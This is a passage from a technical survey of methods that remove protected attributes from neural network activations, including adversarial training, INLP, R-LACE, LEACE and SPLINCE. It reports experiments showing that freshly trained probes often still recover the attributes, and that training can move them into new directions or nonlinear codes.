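In the last row, the hidden attribute is whether two pictures of heads came from the same photograph. This is the only case where adversarial training brought the probe's accuracy close to chance, and it lowered accuracy on the main task by 25 points. For tweet authors, it lowered main-task accuracy by 18 points and the probe's accuracy by only about four.

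Some leakage is unavoidable in several of these tests, because a person's identity largely determines their gender and an author's identity determines their age. But this explains very little of the result for identity in photos. Knowing only a person's gender would allow at most 2.8% accuracy in identifying them, twice the rate for guessing, while the probe's accuracy was 30.2%.

De-censoring helps by giving the probe a better-organised input. It cannot add information about the attribute that the activation lacks, so its success shows that the ordinary fresh probe missed some of the information already in the activation. For identity in photos, the probe with de-censoring did better even than the ordinary probe on the network without an adversary. A fresh probe's failure is therefore weaker evidence that the attribute is gone than it may seem, even when the probe has the same design as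 the adversary.

Probes weaker than the adversary are even more misleading. Song and Shmatikov found much more leakage than earlier work that had tested a similar method with logistic regression, and they attribute the difference to logistic regression being weaker than the adversary.

Giving the adversary more weight did not stop newly trained probes from finding the attribute. For tweet authors and identity in photos, it hurt performance on the main task and lowered the probe's accuracy slightly or not at all. For review authors and race in photos, it made the attribute easier to recover.

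They also tested a method without an adversary, which makes the activations random and penalizes an estimate of the information they carry about the attribute and the input. It worked much better when the attribute was the type of scene. The probe's accuracy fell to 2.3% (3.1% with de-censoring), and main-task accuracy was still 89.8%. But in the test with pairs of heads, main-task accuracy fell to 29.6% while the probe's accuracy stayed at 82.0%.

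An adversary also needs training data in which the attribute varies, but a network can learn features that reveal the attribute without such data. Song and Shmatikov trained networks to recognise gender using faces of only one race, then tested them on faces of four races. Probes identified race with about 61% to 62% accuracy, almost the same as for a network trained on all four races.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

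With newer methods, fresh probes still predict the attribute better than the adversary does. *PASS* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares six adversarial methods on motion data from 24 people. These methods alter the data instead of a hidden layer, so that others can recognise what a person is doing without learning their gender or identity. The adversaries used in training predicted gender with 57% to 65% accuracy, while new classifiers reached 80% to 84%. Always guessing the larger group gives about 57%. For identity, the adversaries were right 5% to 12% of the time and the new classifiers 32% to 48%. One of the six methods, BDQ, rewards uncertainty in the adversary instead of wrong answers, but it hid gender only slightly better, with new classifiers reaching 79.9%.

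Chen and colleagues propose an alternative that uses no adversary. It replaces each recording with one chosen at random from a fixed collection. A network learns the selection probabilities so that the replacement shows the same activity but reveals little about the original person's gender or identity. On the motion data, new classifiers predicted gender and identity no better than guessing, and the activity remained almost as easy to recognise as in the original data. On photographs of faces, a little information about gender remained. New classifiers can therefore fail to find an attribute in data that is still useful, although this method works by discarding the original input.

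*TrustCLIP* (2026) reports that adversarial training succeeded against a different threat, the reconstruction of an image from its activations. Two attackers that were not used in the training also failed to reconstruct the images. However, one of them was a weaker test than a newly trained probe because it had been trained only on unprotected activations. It recovered less detail than an attacker adapted to the protected ones.

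In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict the age of mice from the activity of their genes. The attributes to be hidden were sex, tissue, the sequencing equipment and the study that had produced the sample. In each round of training, they updated the adversary five times to keep it strong, then updated the encoder twice. A logistic probe trained afterwards still recovered considerable information about the attributes. Its accuracy mostly fell as they gave the adversary more weight, but not at every step.

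In this experiment, the probe recovered the attributes even though it was simpler than the adversary, which was a nonlinear network. The attributes were therefore probably not recoverable because the adversary lacked capacity, although Paul and colleagues list this as a possible explanation. They also point out that some leakage is unavoidable if an attribute is correlated with age.

### Activations exported from language models

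Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, applied gradient reversal to the language model Llama-3.1-8B, which they trained to summarise hospital stays. A hospital might store the model's activations for searching or auditing, and someone with access to these but not to the patients' notes could try to infer the patients' race. The researchers attached a linear adversary to the final-layer activation at the last word of the prompt. They then trained linear and nonlinear probes on 20,000 examples split equally among five racial groups, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

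On the best version of the model, the linear probe scored 20.3% and the nonlinear one 20.6%, both statistically indistinguishable from guessing. But there was little leakage to remove, since the probes scored only 23.0% and 21.9% after training without adversarial pressure. The two models' uncertainty ranges overlap.

The result also depended on when training stopped. Liu and colleagues saved versions of the model during training and used separate validation data to select one with little leakage and good summaries, which came from step 1,200. By step 2,000 of the same run, the probes had risen to 22.7% and 22.8%, about as high as without the adversary. Increasing the adversary's weight did not prevent this. At the largest weight, the linear probe was at 22.8% after 2,000 steps, and the model's summary quality score had fallen to about half that of ordinary training.

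Another common way to represent a text is to average the activations over all the words in the prompt. A linear probe could still predict race from this average with about 32% accuracy, even in the version that hid race best at the last word. Training a nonlinear adversary on the average itself lowered the accuracy to 30.8% at best. The researchers suggest that many words each carry a weak sign of race, and that these signs add up in the average.

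The summaries also revealed race. A classifier given only the generated text was right 29.9% of the time, well above the accuracy of the probes on the protected activation. This is possible because the protected activation directly determines only the first word of the summary, and the model can use its activations for the rest of the prompt when it writes the others. But a classifier did about equally well (29.8%) on summaries written by people, so even a perfect imitation of the human summaries would have revealed race to a similar degree.

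## Can a formula remove the attribute instead?

A formula can stop linear probes from predicting an attribute from a trained network's activations, and fitting it often takes less than a second. The protection can be exact on the data used to fit the formula, but nonlinear probes can usually still find the attribute. These methods are projections, which flatten the space of activations along one or more directions. They do not change the encoder, and most do not need labels for the main task.

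The methods are easiest to compare on a small example. Each of four texts has an activation of two numbers. The two texts by women are at (14, 1) and (−2, 7), and the two by men are at (−14, −1) and (2, −7). The mean activation is (6, 4) for the women's texts and (−6, −4) for the men's. The score 0.06x₁ + 0.16x₂ is 1 for both texts by women and −1 for both texts by men, so a linear probe can predict gender perfectly.

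### Removing one probe's direction after another

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. Each round has two steps:

1. Fit a linear probe for the attribute, with weight vector w.
2. Replace every activation x with x − w(w·x)/(w·w), which removes the component of x along w.

The old probe now gives every text the same score. A new probe can often still predict the attribute, so the rounds continue until a new probe does no better than always guessing the largest group. For an attribute with two values, each round deletes one dimension, along with anything else the network stored there.

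In the example, a least-squares probe has weights in the ratio 3 to 8, with less weight on the first number because it varies more within each group. Removing that direction moves the women's mean from (6, 4) to about (3.9, −1.5) and the men's mean to the opposite point. The means still differ, so a second linear probe can beat a constant guess. The second round removes the only remaining dimension and puts all four texts at (0, 0), which also destroys any information about the main task. INLP needs the second round because a probe's weights generally don't point in the direction in which the group means differ.

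Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on embeddings of words they had labelled male-associated, female-associated or neutral. A linear probe's accuracy at telling the two gendered groups apart fell from 100% to 49.3% after 35 rounds. A network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. A support vector machine with a radial kernel, which is also nonlinear, scored no better than chance, so using it as the only nonlinear test would have wrongly suggested that the gender information was gone.

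Learning the directions from data worked better than choosing them by hand. After ten rounds of INLP, a linear probe predicted the attribute with 54.4% accuracy, compared with 80.7% after removing ten directions defined by word pairs such as "woman" and "man".

The method can take many rounds. To hide gender in biographies represented by BERT, the researchers used 300 linear classifiers on activations of 768 numbers. Accuracy at predicting a person's profession fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. The root-mean-square difference between men's and women's true positive rates across professions fell from 0.184 to 0.095.

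### An adversarial game with projections

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, replaced the sequence of probes with a single game:

min over v, max over P: Σ ℓ(zᵢ, v·Pxᵢ)

A linear probe with weights v is trained to predict the attribute zᵢ of each example, with loss ℓ. To maximize the probe's loss, the opponent chooses a projection P that removes at most k directions. This is the same contest as in adversarial training, except that P replaces the encoder and the objective has no main-task term. The limit of k directions keeps the opponent from deleting everything.

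Projections are hard to optimize with gradient methods because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. R-LACE allows these averages too, which makes the game convex in the probe's parameters and concave in P. It then alternates gradient steps on the probe and P, moving P back into the allowed set after each step.

For an attribute with two values, k = 1 is enough in principle. Linear guardedness requires equal group means, and the difference between two means is a single direction. Removing that direction, (6, 4) in the example, is therefore the exact solution, and no game is needed. On the word embeddings, R-LACE brought a linear probe's accuracy close to 50% by removing one direction, while INLP had not reached chance after removing 20. Nonlinear probes still scored above 90% after R-LACE.

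Ravfogel and colleagues also compared both formulas with gradient reversal on the biographies. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | Gender | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| BERT without further training | 99.3 | 79.1 |
| … with R-LACE, 1 direction | 52.5 | 78.9 |
| … with INLP, 1 direction | 99.0 | 79.1 |
| … with INLP, 100 directions | 53.2 | 71.9 |
| BERT trained to predict profession | 96.9 | 85.1 |
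| … with R-LACE, 1 direction | 54.6 | 85.1 |
| … with INLP, 100 directions | 53.0 | 85.0 |
| … with gradient reversal, linear adversary | 99.2 | 84.9 |
| … with gradient reversal, nonlinear adversary | 99.6 | 84.9 |
| Always guessing the largest group | 53.5 | 30.0 |

Gradient reversal did not hide gender at all from newly trained classifiers, even though its own adversaries ended up close to chance. This is much worse than the results of most experiments with newly trained classifiers, and better settings might have improved it. In the same network, R-LACE hid gender almost completely from linear probes, with practically no loss of accuracy in predicting professions. It did little for fairness there, lowering the difference in true positive rates only from 0.123 to 0.117.

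### LEACE: the smallest edit that works

*LEACE* (Belrose et al.) gives a formula that equalises the group means while changing the activations as little as possible. The group means are equal exactly when the attribute has zero covariance with every component of the activation. If c is the vector of these covariances, replacing each activation x with Px + b changes c to Pc. The edited activations therefore satisfy linear guardedness exactly when Pc = 0. Many matrices P meet this condition, including the zero matrix, which erases all information in x. LEACE chooses the P and b that meet it with the smallest average squared change to the activations.

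To derive the edit for an attribute with two values, let s be the least-squares probe's score, the best linear prediction of the attribute from x. The error of this prediction is uncorrelated with every component of x. A weighted sum of the components is therefore uncorrelated with the attribute exactly when it is uncorrelated with s. The smallest change that makes a component xᵢ uncorrelated with s is to subtract the part of xᵢ that s predicts:

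xᵢ′ = xᵢ − [Cov(xᵢ, s)/Var(s)]·(s − E[s])

Applying this to every component gives LEACE. The argument also holds for any weighted sum of components, so the edit is the smallest under every measure of distance that comes from an inner product, including ordinary distance. In the example, s is 1 or −1 and its covariance with the activation is (6, 4), so LEACE subtracts s·(6, 4) from each text's activation.

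The paper presents the edit geometrically, in terms of whitening. Whitening is a linear change of coordinates W after which the activations vary equally in every direction. With μ for the mean activation, the edit is

r(x) = μ + W⁻¹(I − uuᵀ)W(x − μ), where u = Wc/‖Wc‖

This formula subtracts the mean from the activation, whitens the result, removes its component along the direction in which it covaries with the attribute, undoes the whitening and adds the mean back.

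The two numbers in the example are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 10 and 5, so whitening divides them by 10 and 5. Their covariances with gender, coded as 1 and 0, are (3, 2). Whitening turns this vector into (0.3, 0.4), and scaling it to length 1 gives u = (0.6, 0.8).

| Author | Activation | Whitened | Component along u removed | Whitening undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | (14, 1) | (1.4, 0.2) | (0.8, −0.6) | (8, −3) |
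| Woman | (−2, 7) | (−0.2, 1.4) | (−0.8, 0.6) | (−8, 3) |
| Man | (−14, −1) | (−1.4, −0.2) | (−0.8, 0.6) | (−8, 3) |
| Man | (2, −7) | (0.2, −1.4) | (0.8, −0.6) | (8, −3) |

Both groups now have a mean of (0, 0). LEACE has moved every text by (6, 4) or (−6, −4), a squared distance of 52. Removing the direction (6, 4) with a right-angled projection, the exact solution to the R-LACE game, also equalises the means, but the average squared change is 76.9. Both edits move the texts parallel to (6, 4), but LEACE moves them onto a different line, which is closer on average to their original positions.

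The two groups coincide completely here, so even a nonlinear probe would fail. This is a coincidence of the numbers in this example, because LEACE guarantees only that the groups have equal means.

As He and colleagues point out, LEACE removes at most one whitened direction for an attribute with two values, and none if the means are already equal. For an attribute with k values, it removes at most k − 1. Belrose and colleagues used it to hide part of speech, which had 18 categories, in BERT by removing 17 dimensions. After twenty rounds of INLP had removed 360 dimensions, a linear probe still did better than guessing.

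This difference matters when researchers erase an attribute to measure its causal effect on the output. If the edit deletes hundreds of dimensions, any change in the output may come from other information it removed. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) raises this problem with INLP, which makes random modifications to the activations. The paper proposes replacing INLP with LEACE or with mean projection, which removes the differences between group means.

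Belrose and colleagues also erased part of speech at the input to every layer of several language models. They fitted the formula one layer at a time, because each edit changes the activations that later layers receive. In LLaMA 7B, the error in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing the same number of random directions had no measurable effect. A similar method that ignores correlations between components raised the error to 3.24, so a poorly chosen edit, even a linear one, can make a property look more important than it is.

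### SPLINCE: protecting the main task

LEACE does not use the main-task labels, so it can weaken information that the head needs. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a condition to prevent this. With t for the vector of covariances between the activation and the main-task label, their method, SPLINCE, requires

Pc = 0 and Pt = t

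It uses the edit that changes the activations least while satisfying both conditions. No edit can satisfy both if t is a nonzero multiple of c, because P would have to send the same direction to zero and also leave it unchanged.

Suppose t = (2, 0) in the example, so texts with positive sentiment tend to lie farther to the right. LEACE changes this vector to (1.28, −0.48), which is both shorter and tilted. SPLINCE also slides every text parallel to (6, 4), but stops it on the horizontal axis:

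(x₁, x₂) → (x₁ − 1.5x₂, 0)

The vector (2, 0) does not change. The women's texts end up at 12.5 and −12.5, as do the men's, so the group means are equal, but the average squared change is larger, at 81.25 instead of 52.

However, the advantage disappears if a linear head is refitted without regularisation, the penalty on large weights. In the example, the texts that LEACE puts at (8, −3) and (−8, 3) are the same ones that SPLINCE puts at (12.5, 0) and (−12.5, 0), respectively. A linear head can undo this difference by changing its weights, so the best head makes the same predictions after either method. The same is true in higher dimensions, because both methods discard the same directions. SPLINCE can therefore help when the later layers are frozen and depend on information being in its original place, or when regularisation makes some positions easier to use than others.

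Holstege and colleagues report that SPLINCE gets better results than earlier methods on benchmarks including the biographies and WinoBias, a test of gender stereotypes about occupations. A later comparison found almost no difference between SPLINCE and LEACE, probably because the head was refitted.

### Main-task performance at similar linear leakage

Pont and Garth made that comparison in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (October 2026), testing seven existing erasers and a new method. They measured how well each preserved the main task once linear leakage was below 10%, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect prediction (twice the balanced accuracy, minus 100). The activations came from frozen networks and had been compressed to 128 numbers.

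Their method trains a small nonlinear network to transform the activations before erasure. It scores each property by how much better a linear probe predicts it than a constant guess does. The network is trained to reduce interference, which is how much the main task's score falls when LEACE removes the attribute. The general framework uses topology, the mathematics of connectedness, to summarise interactions among many properties, but these experiments had only one interaction to reduce, between the attribute and the main task. A second version, direct erasure, trains the network to lower the attribute's score while preserving the main task's.

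The first number in each table cell is the method's main-task accuracy on its worst combination of task label and attribute. The second is nonlinear leakage, on the same scale as linear leakage.

| Method | Type of bird; background | Surgeon or nurse; gender | Tweet mentions a user; dialect | Toxic comment; gender or sexuality mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 56.5 / 79.8 | 78.8 / 98.9 | 39.2 / 56.0 | 53.3 / 42.8 |
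| INLP | 27.9 / 71.0 | 59.5 / 93.6 | 52.1 / 53.0 | 55.6 / 31.4 |
| R-LACE | 14.6 / 74.5 | 59.5 / 98.0 | 50.8 / 55.0 | 53.3 / 36.4 |
| LEACE | 13.7 / 74.6 | 59.5 / 98.1 | 50.5 / 55.1 | 52.6 / 36.0 |
| SPLINCE | 13.7 / 75.1 | 59.0 / 97.5 | 50.5 / 56.2 | 52.6 / 36.9 |
| New method, then LEACE | 74.5 / 78.6 | 81.6 / 98.6 | 58.0 / 56.5 | 60.6 / 37.8 |
| Direct erasure | 71.2 / 65.8 | 86.5 / 97.8 | 55.7 / 53.0 | 57.4 / 28.7 |

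LEACE did very badly on the worst group in the bird dataset, although average accuracy fell only from 89.0% to 85.7%. In the training photographs, 95% of birds appeared on their usual background, land or water. The mean activations for the two backgrounds therefore differed partly because the types of bird differed, and LEACE removed both differences. Training the new network first raised worst-group accuracy for all seven erasers on all four datasets, by an average of 21.9 points.

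But it did not hide the attribute better from nonlinear probes. With LEACE, nonlinear leakage was slightly higher on every dataset when the new network came first. For the birds it was 78.6 (a balanced accuracy of about 89%), almost the same as with no erasure. The nonlinear network may help partly by moving information about the attribute into a form that linear probes miss. Direct erasure reduced nonlinear leakage more, but the leakage was still high, especially for gender in the biographies.

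Pont and Garth also fitted separate linear probes for each main-task label. After LEACE, this conditional leakage was 72.4 for the birds and 95.1 for the biographies, even though overall linear leakage was below 10. With the new network first, it fell to 60.8 for the birds but was 95.8 for the biographies. Versions of LEACE that equalise the means within each task label address conditional leakage, and nonlinear erasers address nonlinear leakage, with some loss of main-task performance.

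### Choosing between a formula and adversarial training

The formula's main advantage is that LEACE provably gives exact linear guardedness on the data used to compute its means and covariances. Adversarial training gives no such guarantee, even on its own training data. On new data, LEACE's protection depends on how accurately it estimates the difference between the group means.

LEACE can leave part of the difference between the groups in place because it estimates that difference from a limited sample. For a rough calculation, suppose an activation has 768 independent, normally distributed components with the same spread in both groups. The true means are two standard deviations apart, and LEACE estimates the difference from 10,000 examples, half from each group. The estimate's error then has a length of about √(768 × 4/10,000) = 0.55 standard deviations. After LEACE removes the estimated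 direction, about 0.53 standard deviations of the true difference remain. With enough new labelled data, a linear probe could then predict the attribute with about 60% accuracy. More fitting data would reduce this error, but would not help if the new texts came from a different population.

Both approaches need labels for the attribute. LEACE uses them only to estimate the covariances, and can then edit new activations without labels. Adversarial training also needs a main-task loss, as does any method that explicitly protects the task. INLP, R-LACE and LEACE do not need this loss, so they are more suitable for general-purpose activations whose future uses are unknown.

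The formulas are also much faster when a trained network already exists. In Pont and Garth's tests, LEACE took 0.02 to 0.04 seconds and R-LACE took 39 to 209 seconds. Training the new network and then applying LEACE took 33 to 88 seconds. Adversarial training has to update the encoder, and a trainer may have to repeat it to find a good adversary weight.

LEACE makes the smallest edit, but a small change to the activations can still change other features a lot, as in the bird example. If an encoder in training has been using one direction for both the attribute and the main task, it can learn to represent the task in a different direction. This could preserve more accuracy than LEACE when the attribute and task are correlated, although gradient reversal had no such advantage on the biographies.

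The layers after the edit can also adapt and undo some of the benefit. When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to BERT's activations for the biographies, the difference in true positive rates between men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084, and accuracy on professions fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. Refitting the profession classifier on the edited activations raised accuracy to 78.1%, but it also raised the difference to 0.158, even though LEACE had equalised the group means.

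A nonlinear head can go further and recover the attribute itself, so Ravfogel and colleagues recommend passing the output of linear erasure only to linear classifiers, such as a network's last layer. But that recovery is the aim when the network has to output the hidden attribute later. A trainer could apply LEACE at the chosen layer and retrain a nonlinear head, but the head could recover only what the original encoder happened to store nonlinearly. If the encoder also keeps training with LEACE in place, it can learn to store more of the attribute nonlinearly.

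## Where does the attribute go when its linear trace is suppressed?

When training stops a linear probe from detecting an attribute at a layer, the attribute may have moved to a new direction, disappeared from the layer, or stayed there in a nonlinear form. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), Fel, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire observed all three outcomes in image classifiers and small artificial networks. They also worked out which training choices lead to each outcome.

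These networks were trained either with a penalty on the head for using the attribute's direction or with a formula that removed that direction while the encoder kept training. Neither method used an adversary, but an encoder trained against a linear adversary faces similar pressure to remove a linear trace that may help with the main task.

### Birds on the wrong background

The main experiment used photographs of landbirds and waterbirds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In the 2,066 training images, every landbird was on land and every waterbird on water, so either the bird or the background was enough to predict the label. The test images showed each of 256 new birds on both backgrounds. The network was DINOv2, a pretrained image model, with a small nonlinear head, and training could change all its weights. After ordinary training, its accuracy on the worst combination of bird and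 background was 51.6%.

The background is the attribute here. To find its direction, Fel and colleagues placed 64 birds on both backgrounds and averaged the difference between the two activations. Scaled to length 1, this average is a vector v. They then added a penalty to the main-task loss. They tested seven penalties, and two of them explain most of what happened. With h for the activation and g for the gradient of the head's output with respect to h, these two are the averages, over the training images, of

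Gradient: (g·v)²

Gradient × Input: (g·v)²(h·v)²

The product g·v measures how strongly the output responds when the activation moves along v, and h·v measures how far the activation lies along v. Both penalties aim to stop the head from using the background, but neither requires the encoder to hide it. At the last layer, the penalties raised accuracy on the worst combination to between 93% and 97.7%. Some left the original background probe's accuracy almost perfect, while others reduced it to near chance.

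### Moving to a new direction

If v stays fixed at its initial value, the penalty covers only one direction. In the bird networks, accuracy on the worst combination rose, but the difference between the two backgrounds' mean activations rotated away from v during training. The encoder had started to store the background in directions that the penalty did not cover.

A two-layer linear network shows how a suppressed attribute can move elsewhere in the hidden layer. Suppose the input has a main feature c and an attribute s, each independently +1 or −1, and the correct output is c + s. The encoder stores them separately, as h = (c, s), and the head adds the two numbers. If we then set the second number to 0 before it reaches the head, the head receives (c, 0) and outputs c, so its error is −s. As training continues, gradient descent makes the encoder add s to the first number, which still reaches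 the head. After one step of size 0.1 on the encoder, the first number is c + 0.1s, and after another it is c + 0.19s. The encoder's original copy of s does not change, because no gradient passes through the zeroed number.

Fel and colleagues prove the general rule for such networks:

rate of change of W_s = −(Pw)·E[δ·s]

W_s is the list of weights the encoder uses to write s into the activation, P is the projection that removes the direction, w is the head's weight vector, and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output, which for squared error is the output's error. Almost regardless of how well the original was removed, the new copy starts growing at once if the head reads anything from the remaining directions and the error is correlated with the attribute. A head that performs the main task always meets the first condition.

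The new copy also grows along the direction that the head uses for the main feature, so removing the copy can do more damage than the first removal did. In the example, training only the encoder gives h = (c + s, s). The group means now differ along (1, 1), and removing that direction leaves (c/2, −c/2). The head adds these two numbers and gets 0, so it loses the main feature too. The bird networks show signs of this overlap. With LEACE applied at the last layer and refitted at every step, the cosine similarity between the background and bird-type directions, measured just before the removal, rose from 0.04 to 0.39.

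Recomputing v during training lets the penalty follow the attribute as the encoder changes. With Gradient × Input, updating v every 50 steps was often enough to track these changes, and accuracy on the worst combination rose from about 85% to 95% after the first update. With an update every 5,000 steps, the head's use of the background increased again between updates.

Stopping early can also help if the attribute is strongly correlated with the main features. In that case, training compensates for the removal in two phases. The network first quickly increases its reliance on the main features and regains about half of its dependence on the attribute. It then slowly shifts the rest of the weight back to the attribute. Under simplifying assumptions, Fel and colleagues derive the best moment to stop. For a correlation of 0.95, the output's dependence on the attribute is then about 53% of its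 original level, and only 2% of the extra error from the removal remains. Without any correlation, reducing the error that much would bring the dependence back to 86%.

The attribute may not need to move if the trainer removes the wrong direction. In a small nonlinear network, Fel and colleagues removed the direction of a least-squares probe instead of the difference between means. A new linear probe could still predict the attribute perfectly, and the network's accuracy did not change. In a bird network with a frozen encoder, penalising a logistic probe's direction gave about 80% accuracy on the worst combination, while penalising the difference between means gave about 90%. A probe gives more weight to directions with little other variation because this makes it more accurate, but the head may use the attribute along a different direction.

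### Disappearing from the layer

Gradient × Input can make the encoder discard the background because the penalty is the square of a product, (g·v)(h·v). If g·v is 2 and h·v is 3, the penalty is 36. The head can reduce it to zero by no longer responding to movement along v, which makes g·v zero. The encoder can also reduce it to zero, whatever the head does, by making h·v zero for every image. If v keeps following the background, the encoder cannot avoid the penalty by moving the background information to another direction, and the mean activations for land and water converge.

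The Gradient penalty lacks the factor h·v. With a ReLU head, it sends no gradient to the encoder, because g depends on h only through which units are active. The head can learn to ignore the background while the layer still encodes it. In the bird networks, the original probe's AUROC stayed near 1 under this penalty.

To test this explanation, Fel and colleagues multiplied the gradient that reaches the encoder through h·v by a number between 0 and 1. With small multipliers, the original probe predicted the background as well as it did after ordinary training. Its AUROC dropped abruptly above a critical multiplier, which was lower when the penalty had more weight. Someone who wants the head to ignore an attribute without hiding it can therefore block this part of the gradient.

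The penalty can destroy information about the background, but how much it destroys depends on the network, and the evidence for complete erasure is mixed. In the main comparison, a newly trained nonlinear probe failed along with the original probe, which is consistent with complete erasure. But in a separate analysis of DINOv2 under the same penalty, new linear and nonlinear probes still had an AUROC of 0.84, down from 0.98. In ResNet-50, a different image network, the background remained linearly readable throughout.

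### Staying in a nonlinear form

LEACE gives the two groups the same mean activation, but the encoder can still distinguish them in other ways. Fel and colleagues inserted it at block 9, an intermediate layer of DINOv2, and trained the whole network. At that layer, the original linear probe then had an AUROC of 0.44 for the background, and a refitted linear probe reached 0.59. A nonlinear probe still scored above 0.98. Linear probes could detect the background again within the next two layers.

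The mean activations for land and water were nearly equal at block 9, but the activations varied along different directions in the two groups. A nonlinear probe could use this difference, and it reached an AUROC of 0.842 with only the two directions of greatest variation. The network also did worse on images with the wrong background than with any of the penalties at the same layer, which suggests later layers were still using the background.

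One simple code with equal means is a product. Let the attribute s and another feature c both be +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common, and let the layer store p = s × c:

| Attribute s | Other feature c | Stored p = s × c | p × c |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

The mean of p is 0 for both values of s, so a linear probe fitted to p can't predict s. Multiplying p by c recovers s, because p is s × c and c × c is always 1. The puzzle network used this kind of code, with "food" as the other feature.

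The code depends on c being balanced. If c were +1 in three quarters of each group, the means of p would be +0.5 and −0.5, and a linear probe could read s. The other feature also has to vary independently of the attribute. In the bird experiment, that feature could not have been the type of bird, at least on the training images, where the type of bird always matches the background and the product would always be +1. Fel and colleagues say only that the background survived in the spread of the activations, and do not claim to have found this exact code in DINOv2.

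### How a ReLU layer makes the code

A ReLU layer can produce a product without any special training. For inputs of +1 or −1, a single unit that adds s and c computes

ReLU(s + c) = ½(1 + s + c + s × c)

The term s/2 is linearly readable. If a linear probe can predict s perfectly from the layer as a whole, LEACE subtracts exactly this term from the unit's output and leaves the product in place:

| s | c | ReLU(s + c) | After subtracting s/2 |
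|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Both groups now have a mean of 0.5, but the values for s = +1 are always a distance of 1 from this mean, while the values for s = −1 equal it. Two ReLU units in the next layer can compute that distance, which makes the attribute linearly readable again.

For inputs of other sizes, a ReLU unit only approximates the product. The product term has the correct sign but the size of the smaller input, so inputs of 3 and 0.5 give 0.5 instead of 1.5. Averaging over many units with different weights makes the result smoother. In one of the small networks that Fel and colleagues trained, the code was close to the attribute times a weighted sum of the other features, divided by the length of the whole input. This form explained 92% to 94% of the code's variation.

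They also found the code in networks with random weights. After they removed the linear trace from an untrained network, a nonlinear probe predicted the attribute with an R² of 0.94 to 0.95. (R² is the share of the attribute's variation that a probe predicts, so 0 is no better than a constant guess and 1 is perfect.) Removing the linear trace can therefore leave a nonlinear trace that was there all along. This probably happened to some extent at block 9 as well, since a nonlinear probe fitted to the original DINOv2 also scored above 0.98 after the training with LEACE. Further training can strengthen the nonlinear trace and train the later layers to use it.

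### Why the head has to be nonlinear

A linear head gains nothing from the product code. If it predicts s as α × p, its average squared error is 1 + α², so the best weight is α = 0. Adding a weighted copy of c does not help either. A head with one ReLU unit can recover the attribute exactly:

s = 2·ReLU(p + c) − 1 − p − c

This agrees with Saurez and colleagues' argument about linear output layers. Fel and colleagues tested that argument in a small network by deleting the nonlinear block above the removed direction, so that a linear head read the layer directly. They updated the removed direction every 20 steps. After about 600 steps, the network's accuracy was at chance (0.50 to 0.51), although it could have reached 0.608 without using the attribute. The encoder kept rebuilding the attribute along the direction that the head used for the main features, and each update also removed part of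 those features.

A linear adversary head is not enough to ensure privacy, because the hidden layer can still encode the attribute nonlinearly. In a similar test with updates every 10 steps, a nonlinear probe predicted the attribute with an R² of 0.93, even though the head performed at chance.

In the bird networks, a new probe found no nonlinear trace of the attribute after LEACE at the last layer. Fel and colleagues attribute this to a linear head above that layer. That can't be the whole explanation, because such a trace survived under a linear head in the small network, and they describe the head of their trainable bird networks as nonlinear.

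### How often the removed direction is updated

The small network also shows how timing can affect whether the attribute takes a linear or a nonlinear form. It had one ReLU block below the removed direction and one above it. Its inputs were several main features and one attribute, and it had to predict a yes/no label that depended on all of them. Fel and colleagues recomputed the removed direction every K steps to follow the attribute's current linear trace.

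The researchers measured how well a linear probe predicted the attribute. They then removed the current linear trace again and measured main-task accuracy immediately afterwards. Accuracy should fall if the network relies on a linear copy of the attribute, but only slightly, if at all, if it relies on a nonlinear code.

| Experiment | Linear probe's R² | Accuracy after a new removal | Best possible accuracy | Best without the attribute |
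|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run, K of 20 or more | 0.90 to 0.93 | about 0.50 | 0.806 | 0.652 |
| One run, K of 10 or less | at most 0.014 | 0.80 | 0.806 | 0.652 |
| Five runs, never updated | 1.00 | 0.57 to 0.60 | 0.792 | 0.608 |
| Five runs, K of 20 | 0.12 to 0.27 | 0.79 | 0.792 | 0.608 |

With K at 10 or less, a linear probe detected almost none of the attribute, but a nonlinear probe recovered it with an R² of 0.99. The network used the attribute almost as well as it could have without the intervention.

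A linear copy grows quickly because the head already reads the direction where it appears. The nonlinear code grows slowly because the encoder must learn to write it strongly and later layers must learn to decode it, and training rewards neither much until the other is in place. But an update to the removed direction erases only the linear copy, so when updates are frequent, the linear copy keeps restarting from nothing while the nonlinear code accumulates. With K at 10 or less, the nonlinear part grew from about 4% to 29% of the activation's size.

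The first two rows of the table come from one random starting point per K, so the boundary between 10 and 20 steps is not reliable. In the five-run experiment, K = 20 produced the nonlinear code every time. For the first 500 steps, these runs looked like a linear rebuild, with a linear R² of 0.89 to 0.98 just before each update. Between steps 600 and 800, accuracy after a new removal rose to within 0.01 of the best possible, so an experiment that ended at step 500 would have led to the opposite conclusion.

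Adversarial training with a linear adversary usually updates the adversary at nearly every step, so it is closer to refitting a direction with a small K than with a large one. The comparison is loose because an adversary, unlike a refitted direction, lags behind the encoder. Still, the comparison is consistent with the puzzle solver's network, in which gradient reversal left a linear probe close to chance while a nonlinear probe and the network's own output could still recover "country".

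### Five levels of reading

Since the attribute can end up in different places, the claim that it is "still readable" depends on what we allow the probe to change. Fel and colleagues define five levels, starting from the linear probe that supplied the training signal:

| Level | Probe applied after training | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
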